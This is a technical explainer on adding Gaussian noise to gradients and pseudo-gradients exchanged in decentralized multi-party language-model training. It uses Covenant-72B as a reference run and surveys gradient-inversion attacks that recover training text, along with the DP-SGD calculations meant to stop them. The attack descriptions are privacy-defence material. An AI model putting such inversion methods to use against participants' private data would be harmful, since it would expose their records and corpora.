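# Gaussian-Noise Differential Privacy for Gradients Shared Between AI Developers

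## What developers' machines exchange, and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results computed from sensitive data. It limits how much any single entry in the data can change what an outsider sees, and programs usually meet it by adding random noise to their results. Computer scientists developed it in the 2000s for databases about people, such as medical records, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to training neural networks. In training, the noise normally follows the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

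A newer use arises when several organisations train one AI model together. Each keeps its training text on its own machines, but the machines must send each other numbers computed from that text, and a recipient may be able to recover the text from them. Gaussian noise can limit this, but how well it works depends on what the machines send and what their owners want to hide.

### Gradients and pseudo-gradients

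A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training compares the prediction with the token that came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient contains one number for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter were increased slightly. A training step uses the gradient to move each parameter a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss on that text.

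A very simple model has one parameter $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. Let $w = 1$, and let the training example pair $x = 3$ with the true answer 5. The model predicts 3, the squared error is $(3-5)^2 = 4$, and the gradient is $2 \cdot 3 \cdot (3-5) = -12$. Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient raises $w$ to 1.12 and the prediction to 3.36. Anyone who knows $w$, $x$ and the gradient can also solve for the true answer, 5. The algebra is harder with billions of parameters, but researchers have recovered readable text from the gradients of real language models.

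In data-parallel training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, the set of text sequences used in one step. The machines average their gradients and all apply the same step, so the copies stay identical. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre, but over the internet the gradients are too big. At 32 bits per entry, the gradient of a model with 72.7 billion parameters fills about 291 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each exchange takes about ten minutes even for a model with 600 million parameters.

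The usual remedy is to communicate less often. Each peer, meaning one organisation's machine or cluster in the joint run, takes a number of training steps alone on its own text. It then subtracts its copy of the model from the shared version it started from. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, and the peers exchange and average these instead of gradients. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, works this way, and according to Epoch AI its developers could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the wider literature, this pattern is called federated learning. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a survey from October 2026, describes it as a loose federation of devices that train locally and combine their models, either through a central server or directly with one another.

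Each local step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so a sentence used in the first step also affects every later step. A pseudo-gradient is therefore not simply a sum of the gradients of separate texts.

### Covenant-72B, a reference run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest run of this kind for which the developers have published full settings. Independent participants trained a language model of 72.7 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 peers took part over the course of the run. No more than 20 could contribute to a single round, and an average of 16.9 did.

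In round $t$, peer $r$ starts from the shared parameters $\theta^{(t)}$, takes $H = 30$ local steps and arrives at $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$. It then computes

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

$$u_r^{(t)} = \Delta_r^{(t)} + \beta\, e_r^{(t)}$$

$$\widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(u_r^{(t)})\big)$$

$$e_r^{(t+1)} = u_r^{(t)} - \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

The first line is the pseudo-gradient. The second adds the residual $e_r$, which the peer has carried over from earlier rounds, to give $u_r$. The third turns $u_r$ into the message the peer sends. Top-k keeps the 64 entries with the largest absolute values in each block of 4,096 and sets the others to zero, and $Q$ rounds each remaining entry to two bits. The last line sets the new residual to everything that the selection and rounding left out. The peer multiplies this residual by $\beta = 0.95$ and adds it to its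 next pseudo-gradient, so that small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

For example, suppose the peer can send only one entry from a block of four (ignoring rounding). If the pseudo-gradient is (5, 1, 3, −2), the peer sends (5, 0, 0, 0) and stores (0, 1, 3, −2). If the next pseudo-gradient is (1, 1, 1, −1), the peer adds 0.95 times what it stored, gets (1, 1.95, 3.85, −2.9) and sends the 3.85. Of that, 2.85 comes from text the peer processed in the previous round.

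All peers then apply the same average:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Here $R$ is the number of contributing peers and $\alpha$ is a step size, which the developers lowered from 1 to 0.65 late in training.

Compression keeps one entry in 64, storing its value in two bits and its position in twelve. This makes the message about 146 times smaller than the full list, roughly 2 gigabytes instead of 291. The message still contains more than a billion numbers that depend on the peer's text, and the selection rule does not favour numbers that reveal little.

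The run also does not keep the messages confidential. Each peer uploads its message to a storage bucket whose location all participants can see. A validator, a program that scores the uploads, picks the ones that will enter the average, and all participants download those directly. Lidin and colleagues count an average of 24.4 active peers per round, of which 16.9 contribute, so typically seven or eight peers per round exposed a message that did not contribute to the model. The run also rescales messages relative to their median length to stop a single peer from dominating the average, but this happens after the upload, so participants can still read the original messages in the bucket.

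Two figures follow from these settings, and any privacy calculation for such a run needs both. Each local step uses 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one message draws on

$$192 \times 30 = 5{,}760 \text{ sequences},$$

or about 11.8 million tokens. The main phase of training covered 1.09 trillion tokens. Twenty peers that shared them equally would process 54.5 billion each, and 54.5 billion divided by 11.8 million gives roughly 4,600 messages per peer.

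The 5,760 is exact for a peer on the standard settings, but the 4,600 assumes an ideal run in which all twenty places are always full. The real run had fewer peers, so it needed more rounds. The checkpoint at the end of the main phase is numbered 6,100 and the final one 6,190. A peer that took part from beginning to end would have sent about a third more messages than the ideal figure, so an estimate that uses 4,600 understates the privacy loss.

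Covenant-72B had little to protect. In its main phase, peers downloaded portions of DCLM, a public collection of web text, so even a perfect reconstruction of a peer's data would have yielded pages that anyone could fetch. The concern is what the same traffic would reveal if each peer trained on its own private text. Private text would also disable one of the run's checks on cheating, because the validator needs a copy of a peer's assigned text to test whether the peer's update improves the model more on that text than on random text.

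### One company's sites and rival organisations

Google also trains models across distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google owns the text, the chips and both ends of every link, so its concern is eavesdroppers, and ordinary encryption protects against them. Encryption doesn't protect two rival developers from each other, because the recipient who decrypts a message is the party the sender wants to keep the data from.

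The runs that do cross organisational boundaries come from smaller companies. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research has been training the 40-billion-parameter Consilience; both admitted only approved participants. Pluralis Research takes a different approach. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that 330 contributor nodes, mostly using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. The model's layers were split into seven successive stages, and each worker held only one stage. Workers therefore send activations (the intermediate results a stage computes from the text) to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. Workers in the same stage also average a small part of their weights from time to time.

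These training runs are small compared with those at the frontier. Clark estimates in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B ran on perhaps 160 chips at a time, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a leading model. Epoch AI judged in December 2025 that the frontier companies were unlikely to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. Covenant-72B, Consilience and the Agora model all learned from public datasets. The case of rival developers pooling private corpora by exchanging pseudo-gradients is so far hypothetical, but Covenant-72B provides realistic numbers for analysing it.

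### Four kinds of secret

A developer that brought private text to such a run could have four quite different things to hide.

1. A single record, such as a patient's letter, a customer's email or a source file with a password in it. The harm comes from exposure of that one item.
2. A whole corpus: a publisher's archive, say, or a million worked solutions that the developer paid experts to write. No single page matters much, and the value lies in having all of them. A competitor who recovered a tenth of the pages, none of them sensitive, would still have taken something.
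3. Facts about the corpus, above all its mixture. Lidin and colleagues publish theirs. The last phase of Covenant-72B used about 27% instruction data, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% mathematics, with ordinary web text for the rest. A commercial developer might well regard such a recipe as a trade secret.
4. The model's weights. In Covenant-72B they cannot be secret from the participants, because every peer computes $\theta^{(t+1)}$ for itself. In Agora no contributor ever holds the complete set.

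Differential privacy was first developed to protect individual records. In announcing its guidelines on the subject, NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies "privacy risk to individuals" whose information appears in a dataset. The wording of the definition determines whether it can also protect a corpus, a data mixture or a set of model weights.

### The definition

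Differential privacy is defined using pairs of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one privacy unit, the thing the guarantee protects. For example, a file might hold four letters from patients, A, B, C and D, with C and D written by the same patient. If the unit is one letter, removing C gives a neighbour containing A, B and D. If the unit is everything one patient wrote, removing both C and D gives a neighbour containing only A and B. A guarantee means little unless the reader knows which unit it uses.

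Now let $M$ be a randomised procedure, for instance everything a peer does between reading its text and sending its messages. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, with the Greek letters epsilon and delta, if for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$, in either order, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

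The presence of one unit can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would be without that unit, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Small values of both mean strong protection.

Suppose a rival asks a developer whether its corpus contains a certain memo. The developer tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the developer tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. The answer is yes with probability 3/4 if the memo is in the corpus and 1/4 if it isn't. Each answer is at most three times as likely in one case as in the other, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 1.1, and $\delta$ is zero.

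To see what $\delta$ adds, suppose a fault makes the procedure skip the coins one time in a million and print the true answer with a stamp certifying it. A stamped yes then has probability one in a million if the memo is there and zero if it is not. Multiplying zero by $e^{\varepsilon}$ still gives zero, so the guarantee needs $\delta = 10^{-6}$ to allow for the fault. With Gaussian noise the failure is less complete, and $\delta$ covers a range of unlikely outputs that favour one dataset over the other by somewhat more than the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$.

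Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, has a guarantee of this form. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) state it as $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for a unit of one 1,024-token sequence. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, an outcome that had one chance in a thousand without a given sequence has at most about 7.4 in a thousand with it. The training pipeline splits long documents into several sequences and can draw the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate units. A person whose story fills three sequences, or appears in seven copies, therefore has weaker protection than $\varepsilon = 2$ suggests.

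The output in the definition has to include everything the attacker sees. If a company trains alone and publishes only the finished model, the output is that model. A participant in a run like Covenant-72B can read every message that every other peer uploads, so the output is the whole series of about 4,600. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" destroy privacy, and the messages in a long training run amount to many answers about the same text.

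A message computed from 5,760 sequences can still reveal information about one of them. Dwork and Roth illustrate the problem with two queries to a medical database. The first counts the people with the sickle cell trait, and the second counts the people with the trait who are not named X. Both answers concern large groups, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. Similarly, if a message is a plain sum of gradients over a batch, a reader who already has every sequence but one can subtract their gradients to get the gradient of the last. Differential privacy must hold even against this reader, because its inequality applies to every pair of neighbours, whatever the reader's knowledge or computing power. A peer can meet this requirement by scaling down any unit's contribution that exceeds a fixed length and adding Gaussian noise before anything leaves its machines.

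### What happens after the noise

Once an output satisfies the definition, no computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless the computation uses the private data again. This property is called post-processing. If $f$ is any computation that doesn't use the private data again, then $f(M(D))$ falls in a set $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ falls in the set of outputs that $f$ maps into $T$, and the inequality already holds for that set. The rival who heard "yes" about the memo can compare the answer with other files or analyze it on a supercomputer, but the odds from that answer remain three to one.

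If a peer's noisy messages satisfy the definition, post-processing extends the same guarantee for that peer's text to the average that the others form from the messages, the shared model that results, and any product that someone later builds on that model. Compressing the messages after adding noise doesn't weaken the guarantee either. But if the peer computes the residual before adding noise and then feeds it into the next message, it has used the private data again, and post-processing no longer covers that step. Post-processing also doesn't cover the next round of training, because the peer returns to its own text, and each return adds to the total privacy loss.

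### The world with the record and the world without it

The inequality compares two worlds that differ in only one unit. It does not compare the attacker's knowledge before and after the messages arrive, although most people would first take privacy to mean that. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a before-and-after standard, that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, which introduced the term, showed that a formal version of this standard is impossible to achieve and, in a variant of the result, that even people who are not in the database are at risk. Dwork proposed instead to measure the added risk a person runs by taking part.

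The standard illustration is a medical study finding that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads it and raises a smoker's premiums. The insurer now knows more about him, and he is worse off, but the study would have reached the same finding if he had not taken part. Dwork and Roth conclude that the study did not leak his information. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a 2022 paper on the US census, makes the related objection that a before-and-after comparison counts every piece of general knowledge as a privacy violation, including the link between smoking and cancer.

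This is reasonable for a patient, since the purpose of the study is general knowledge, but a developer may see it differently. Suppose that two fifths of a peer's corpus is code in one programming language. Its messages make the shared model better at that language, and the other participants correctly infer that the peer owns a lot of such code. A guarantee that protects individual files can hold and still allow this inference, because the definition compares the corpus with and without one file, and the mixture is nearly identical in both cases.

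## What unprotected updates reveal

A peer that sends its gradients without noise can expose the text it computed them from, sometimes word for word. Researchers call recovering training data this way "gradient inversion". They usually assume an "honest but curious" attacker, who follows the training protocol and only studies the messages they receive. Any participant in a run like Covenant-72B could be such an attacker.

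### Why a gradient carries its inputs

In the one-parameter model of the previous section, the gradient was $2 \cdot 3 \cdot (3-5)$, which is the input, 3, times a term that depends on the error. The large layers of a language model follow the same pattern. Most of the parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights $W$. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the input for one token in the batch, so that the layer's output is $Y = XW$. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is then

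$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}.$$

The second factor is the error signal, the rate at which the loss would rise with each output. Suppose one token enters the layer as (1, 2, 0) and the error signal for the layer's two outputs is (0.5, −1). The gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns are multiples of (1, 2, 0), so a reader can learn the direction of the input without seeing the error signal. If a second token enters as (0, 1, 1), each column becomes a mixture of the two inputs. All such mixtures lie in one plane, so the reader can still rule out any candidate input outside it. A third token can add a direction outside that plane, in which case the mixtures fill the whole three-dimensional space and the reader can no longer rule out any candidate.

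A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers that feeds the first layers. The list's length is the model's hidden dimension, for example 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Participants in a joint run have the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. If a batch contains fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, they can check which embeddings fit the batch's gradient, and almost no embedding of a token outside the batch will fit.

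### Recovery from small batches

Early attacks started from a guess, computed its gradient and adjusted the guess until the gradients matched. This suits images, because pixels can change gradually, but it suits text less well because there is no word halfway between two others. LAMP, one of the better attacks of this type, scored 8.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against GPT-2 with a batch of eight short sentences. ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) instead tested candidate tokens against the directions in the gradient and scored 100 on the same task.

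The DAGER attack scored between 98.2 and 99.7 on LLaMA-2 7B with 128 sentences per batch, depending on the dataset. On the smaller GPT-2, it ran into the limit that the three-token example illustrates. With film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, it scored 98.0 for 32 sentences, 2.8 for 64 and zero for 128. Larger models usually have larger hidden dimensions, so the same batch is easier to recover from their gradients.

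Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested longer texts (film reviews of up to 512 tokens) and models of up to eight billion parameters. For a batch of eight reviews on GPT-J-6B, their attack reached a ROUGE-1 score of 88.4, compared with 69.3 for DAGER. They also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. Such a batch could hold 65,536 tokens, sixteen times the model's hidden dimension.

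The SOMP results warrant some caution. The paper's main comparison reports ROUGE-L scores, which reward tokens in the right order, but its appendix labels the same figures as ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent tokens. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) had no access to the original code, so they wrote their own version of SOMP for *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, and it did not recover a single complete sentence. That result is compatible with the reported scores, since ROUGE gives credit for fragments, but a high score doesn't mean an attacker can read whole documents.

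Shrikanth and colleagues also built their own attack, for a participant who sees only the average of everyone's gradients. The attacker first subtracts their own contribution, then subtracts each sentence they recover, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. The same kind of subtraction can expose one patient from two queries to a medical database. In a test with four clients, each holding 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The average covered 2,048 tokens, more than the model's hidden dimension of 768. In the same test with emails from the energy company Enron, the attack recovered 123 of 128.

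The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout, such as the Pythia family and GPT-J. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, of which 38 were correct. Recovery of Enron emails was complete when sequences were capped at 48 tokens but dropped sharply at a cap of 96, where a third of the accepted sentences were wrong.

### Weak noise

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a peer adds Gaussian noise to every entry of its gradient. They used Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters, and 16-token passages from Wikipedia. Their attack gradually moves candidate embeddings towards the directions in the gradient instead of accepting or rejecting each token outright. The table gives the attack's ROUGE-1 scores, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

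| Passages in batch | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Without noise, DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 on the same batches. At every nonzero noise level in the table it scored zero, because the noise shifts the directions slightly, so the correct tokens fail its strict test. Just storing the gradients in a 16-bit format also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but lowered TIGER's score for four passages only from 99.1 to 94.5.

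The number of passages mattered more than their length. At $\sigma = 5 \times 10^{-5}$, TIGER scored 91.2 on a single passage of 128 tokens but 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens each, although both totaled 128 tokens.

Kalikman and colleagues added noise but did not clip the gradients or calculate a privacy loss, so the defence had no epsilon. They therefore overstate the result when they describe these reconstructions as the first to succeed in settings defended by differential privacy. Even if a peer had clipped each passage's contribution to length 1, the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma = 10^{-3}$, would have been a thousandth of that length, which is far too little for a useful guarantee.

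The peers could also have added more noise, because in a separate fine-tuning test the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until $\sigma$ exceeded $10^{-2}$, ten times the highest level in the table. The reconstruction experiment didn't test noise that strong, so it doesn't show whether any text could still be recovered. Li and Li ran a smaller test on GPT-2 with one film review, and ROUGE-1 fell from 78.1 at $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ to 9.6 at $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

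### Several local steps

In the published tests, taking many local steps before sharing a pseudo-gradient did little to hide the inputs. Li and Li let a client train GPT-2 on its Rotten Tomatoes sentences before sending an update. ROUGE-1 for the recovered text was 99.1 after two passes through the data, 95.3 after ten and 95.7 after twenty. Petrov and colleagues had found almost the same for DAGER, with 98.4 after two passes and 96.0 after twenty. Shrikanth and colleagues tried 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates and recovered the same number of sentences with each.

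A likely reason is that the weights hardly change at a low learning rate, so the pseudo-gradient stays close to a sum of ordinary gradients. When Petrov and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, DAGER's score fell to 84.2.

However, these clients trained repeatedly on the same few sentences. The DAGER test used 16 sentences in batches of four, so twenty passes took 80 steps. A Covenant-72B peer takes only 30 steps but trains on 192 new sequences in each, for a total of 5,760. The tests are good evidence that local steps alone offer little protection, but they do not show that an attacker could separate that many sequences.

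### Finding substitutes for the data

An attacker may not need the original text. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with two versions of a model, from before and after fine-tuning. They computed gradients for a large set of public documents and selected the documents whose combined gradient most closely matched the direction from the first version to the second. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on those documents.

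On AG News, a task that involves sorting news articles into four categories, a model trained on 1,000 documents selected in this way was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for random selection from the same pool and 88% for the real training data. The pool consisted of Wikipedia passages, so it contained none of the real data. In a second test, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and general web text, the selection lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. The method did less well on other tasks. On one that involved sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, accuracy was 60%, compared with 40% for random selection and 88% for the real data.

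The selected documents did not look much like the originals. On AG News, their vocabulary overlapped 85% with that of the real data, barely more than the 82% for random documents. The method finds substitute text that trains a model in a similar way, so it would not expose a patient's letter. But a developer who has paid for a corpus could still suffer a serious loss if someone else obtained a working substitute.

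This result is closer to a run like Covenant-72B than the inversion experiments are, because a pseudo-gradient is also a difference between two versions of a model. The fine-tuning sets held 10,000 examples of at most 64 tokens, or up to 640,000 tokens in total, about an eighteenth of what one Covenant message covers. The method also does not need to separate one text from another, so the hidden dimension does not limit it in the same way. Morris and colleagues had only two versions of each model and had to interpolate the stages between them, whereas a participant in a joint run would see a real new version every round. But they had the exact weights, while Covenant's peers send heavily compressed differences.

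### From test batches to real messages

The inversion attacks fall far short of the scale of Covenant-72B. The largest aggregate that Shrikanth and colleagues tested held 65,536 tokens, and the recovery rate approached zero as the aggregates grew. One Covenant message covers 180 times as many tokens. Kalikman and colleagues expect their attack to lose its signal once the number of tokens reaches the model's hidden dimension, which is typically 8,192 for models of about 70 billion parameters. A single local step of Covenant-72B covers 393,216 tokens, 48 times that dimension, and a full message covers 1,440 times that dimension.

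Compression may make inversion harder still, though the evidence is limited. Kalikman and colleagues list it among the defences whose effect remains to be studied. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack on BERT-type models still worked against pruning, which deletes small gradient entries much as Top-k does.

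Other kinds of training run may be easier targets. A hospital that fine-tunes a model and computes each message from a few dozen letters would be within range of the published attacks. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a server that tampers with the model it distributes can get around the token limit, even for LoRA fine-tuning, in which clients train only small add-on matrices. Agora's workers also exchange activations, which carry risks too. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a way to turn activations back into text, although it requires the model's weights, which no Agora contributor holds in full.

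The experiments suggest that recovering text word for word from a Covenant-sized message is much harder than from a small batch, and probably beyond the attacks published so far. They do not establish that it is impossible. The compressed message takes up roughly 2 gigabytes, which is more than enough space for the text. At 18 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 262,000, the 11.8 million tokens would fit into about 27 megabytes. This doesn't prove that the message determines the text, but the message's size gives no reason to doubt it.

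Later attacks have also overcome the limits of earlier ones. LAMP failed on updates computed from eight sentences, but DAGER could still recover the text. DAGER was limited by the model's hidden dimension. Shrikanth and colleagues then overcame that limit by using a wider part of the network, where the number of distinct tokens matters more than the total number of tokens.

The same caution applies to defences. When Shrikanth and colleagues clipped the gradients, their attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, since scaling a vector down leaves its direction unchanged. It recovered none at any noise level they tried, but this doesn't prove that a little noise is enough. DAGER also failed under noise, yet at $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ TIGER recovered nearly all of a single passage from gradients on which DAGER had scored zero.

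## The Gaussian mechanism for a single message

To use the Gaussian mechanism, a peer first limits the length of each example's contribution and then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Researchers call training with this mechanism DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, give its usual form. For one batch, the peer

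1. computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example $i$ separately;
2. clips each gradient, which means scaling it down to length $C$ if it is longer and leaving it alone otherwise;
3. adds up the clipped gradients;
4. adds to every entry of the sum an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$;
5. divides by the expected batch size $B$ and sends the result.

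In symbols, the message is

$$m = \frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + Z\Big], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The divisor must be fixed, because the true size of a randomly drawn batch can depend on whether a certain record (here, one token sequence) exists. A pseudo-gradient is not a sum of this kind, so a peer must adapt the steps before using them in a run like Covenant-72B.

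### Why clipping fixes the sensitivity

Let $C = 1$, and let a batch hold three examples with gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −2). Their lengths are 5, 0.6 and 2. Clipping shortens (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −2) to (0, −1), so the sum is (1.2, −0.2). Without the first example, the sum would be (0.6, −1), which is a distance of 1 from the original sum. No example could change the sum by more than this, because every clipped gradient has length at most 1. The sensitivity is therefore $C$, which the peer knows before looking at any data.

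When developers clip gradients in ordinary training, they usually clip the combined gradient of the whole batch, to stop one bad step from destabilizing the run. This also limits the sensitivity, but the noise would have to be as large as the entire signal, because the combined gradient has length at most $C$ and a single example could reverse it in the worst case, a change of $2C$. If the peer clips each example's gradient separately, 192 examples that agree can add up to a vector of length $192C$, while each contributes at most $C$.

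Measuring sensitivity by Euclidean length works well for Gaussian noise and long vectors. The Laplace mechanism, which draws noise from a more sharply peaked distribution, needs noise proportional to the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. For a vector with 72.7 billion entries and Euclidean length 1, that sum can reach about 270,000. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a range of noise distributions between the two in DP-SGD and found that Gaussian noise did at least as well as the others.

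### Removing a record and replacing it

The bound of $C$ applies when the neighbouring dataset is missing one record. If that record is replaced with a different one instead, the sum loses one vector of length up to $C$ and gains another, and it can change most when the two gradients point in opposite directions. Replacing (3, 4) in the example with (−3, −4) changes the clipped sum from (1.2, −0.2) to (0, −1.8), a distance of 2. The sensitivity is therefore $2C$, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) states that this stricter definition requires twice the noise.

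A developer needs the removal definition to hide whether its corpus contains a certain contract, and the replacement definition if a rival already knows the contract is there and wants to learn the price in it. Most software, including the widely used library Opacus, calculates epsilon for removal. When Pradhan and colleagues attacked models trained with DP-SGD, they could tell two candidate records apart more reliably than the removal epsilon allowed, but stayed within the limit set by the replacement epsilon.

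Covenant-72B's batches always hold 192 sequences, so deleting one would leave the batch a sequence short. The zero-out convention, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), suits this case because it replaces the deleted record with a blank one. If the blank record's gradient is zero, the sensitivity stays at $C$.

### From noise to epsilon

Write $\Delta$ for the sensitivity. The textbook rule for choosing the noise is

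$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

The theorem restricts $\varepsilon$, but papers often omit the restriction. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, and Rinberg and colleagues both state the rule for any positive $\varepsilon$. The omission doesn't seem to have affected their experiments, for which they describe more exact methods, but a developer who copied the formula could make a serious error.

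*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) derives a condition that holds for every $\varepsilon$ and depends on the noise only through $\mu = \Delta/\sigma$, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

Take two neighbouring datasets whose clipped sums lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the message's position along the line through the two sums helps to tell them apart. Let $t$ be that position in units of $\sigma$, measured from the sum without the record. If the record is absent, $t$ follows a bell curve centred on 0. If it is present, the curve has the same shape and its centre is at $\mu$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at $t$ is the privacy loss of that particular message:

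$$L = \mu t - \frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

When the record is present, $t$ averages $\mu$, so $L$ is itself Gaussian with mean $\mu^2/2$ and standard deviation $\mu$. In the definition of differential privacy, the set $S$ that puts the guarantee under most strain contains exactly the messages with $L$ above $\varepsilon$, which are those with $t$ above $\varepsilon/\mu + \mu/2$. Inserting the probabilities of this set under the two curves gives Balle and Wang's condition:

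$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\Big) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\Big) \le \delta,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. The mechanism satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if and only if this inequality holds.

Suppose a peer sets $\sigma = C$, so that $\mu = 1$ for removal, and chooses $\delta = 10^{-5}$. At $\varepsilon = 4.38$, the left-hand term is $\Phi(-3.88)$, or about $5.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The other term is $e^{4.38}$, about 80, times $\Phi(-4.88)$, or about $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The difference is about $10^{-5}$, which matches $\delta$, so the exact answer is $\varepsilon \approx 4.38$. The textbook formula, used outside its range, gives 4.84. The table repeats the comparison for other values of $\mu$ with the same $\delta$.

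| $\mu$ | Textbook $\varepsilon$ | Exact $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 9.69 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 48.4 | 91.8 |
| 1,000 | 4,845 | about 504,000 |

At this $\delta$ the two formulas agree near $\varepsilon = 8.4$. Below that point the textbook formula overestimates $\varepsilon$, so a peer who relies on it adds some unnecessary noise. For $\varepsilon = 1$ the exact condition requires $\sigma = 3.73\Delta$, but the textbook formula gives $4.84\Delta$. Above the crossing the textbook formula underestimates $\varepsilon$, and the error grows quickly because the textbook estimate is proportional to $\mu$ while the true $\varepsilon$ eventually grows as $\mu^2/2$.

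The row for $\mu = 2$ also applies to the peer with $\sigma = C$ if its concern is replacement. The noise is the same, but $\varepsilon$ rises from 4.38 to 10.0. A general rule converts a removal guarantee into a replacement guarantee by doubling $\varepsilon$ and multiplying $\delta$ by $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$. Here it would give $\varepsilon = 8.76$ with $\delta$ about 81 times larger. Pradhan and colleagues point out that this rule is looser than necessary. The exact condition gives $\varepsilon$ of about 7.7 at that larger $\delta$.

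### What delta means for Gaussian noise

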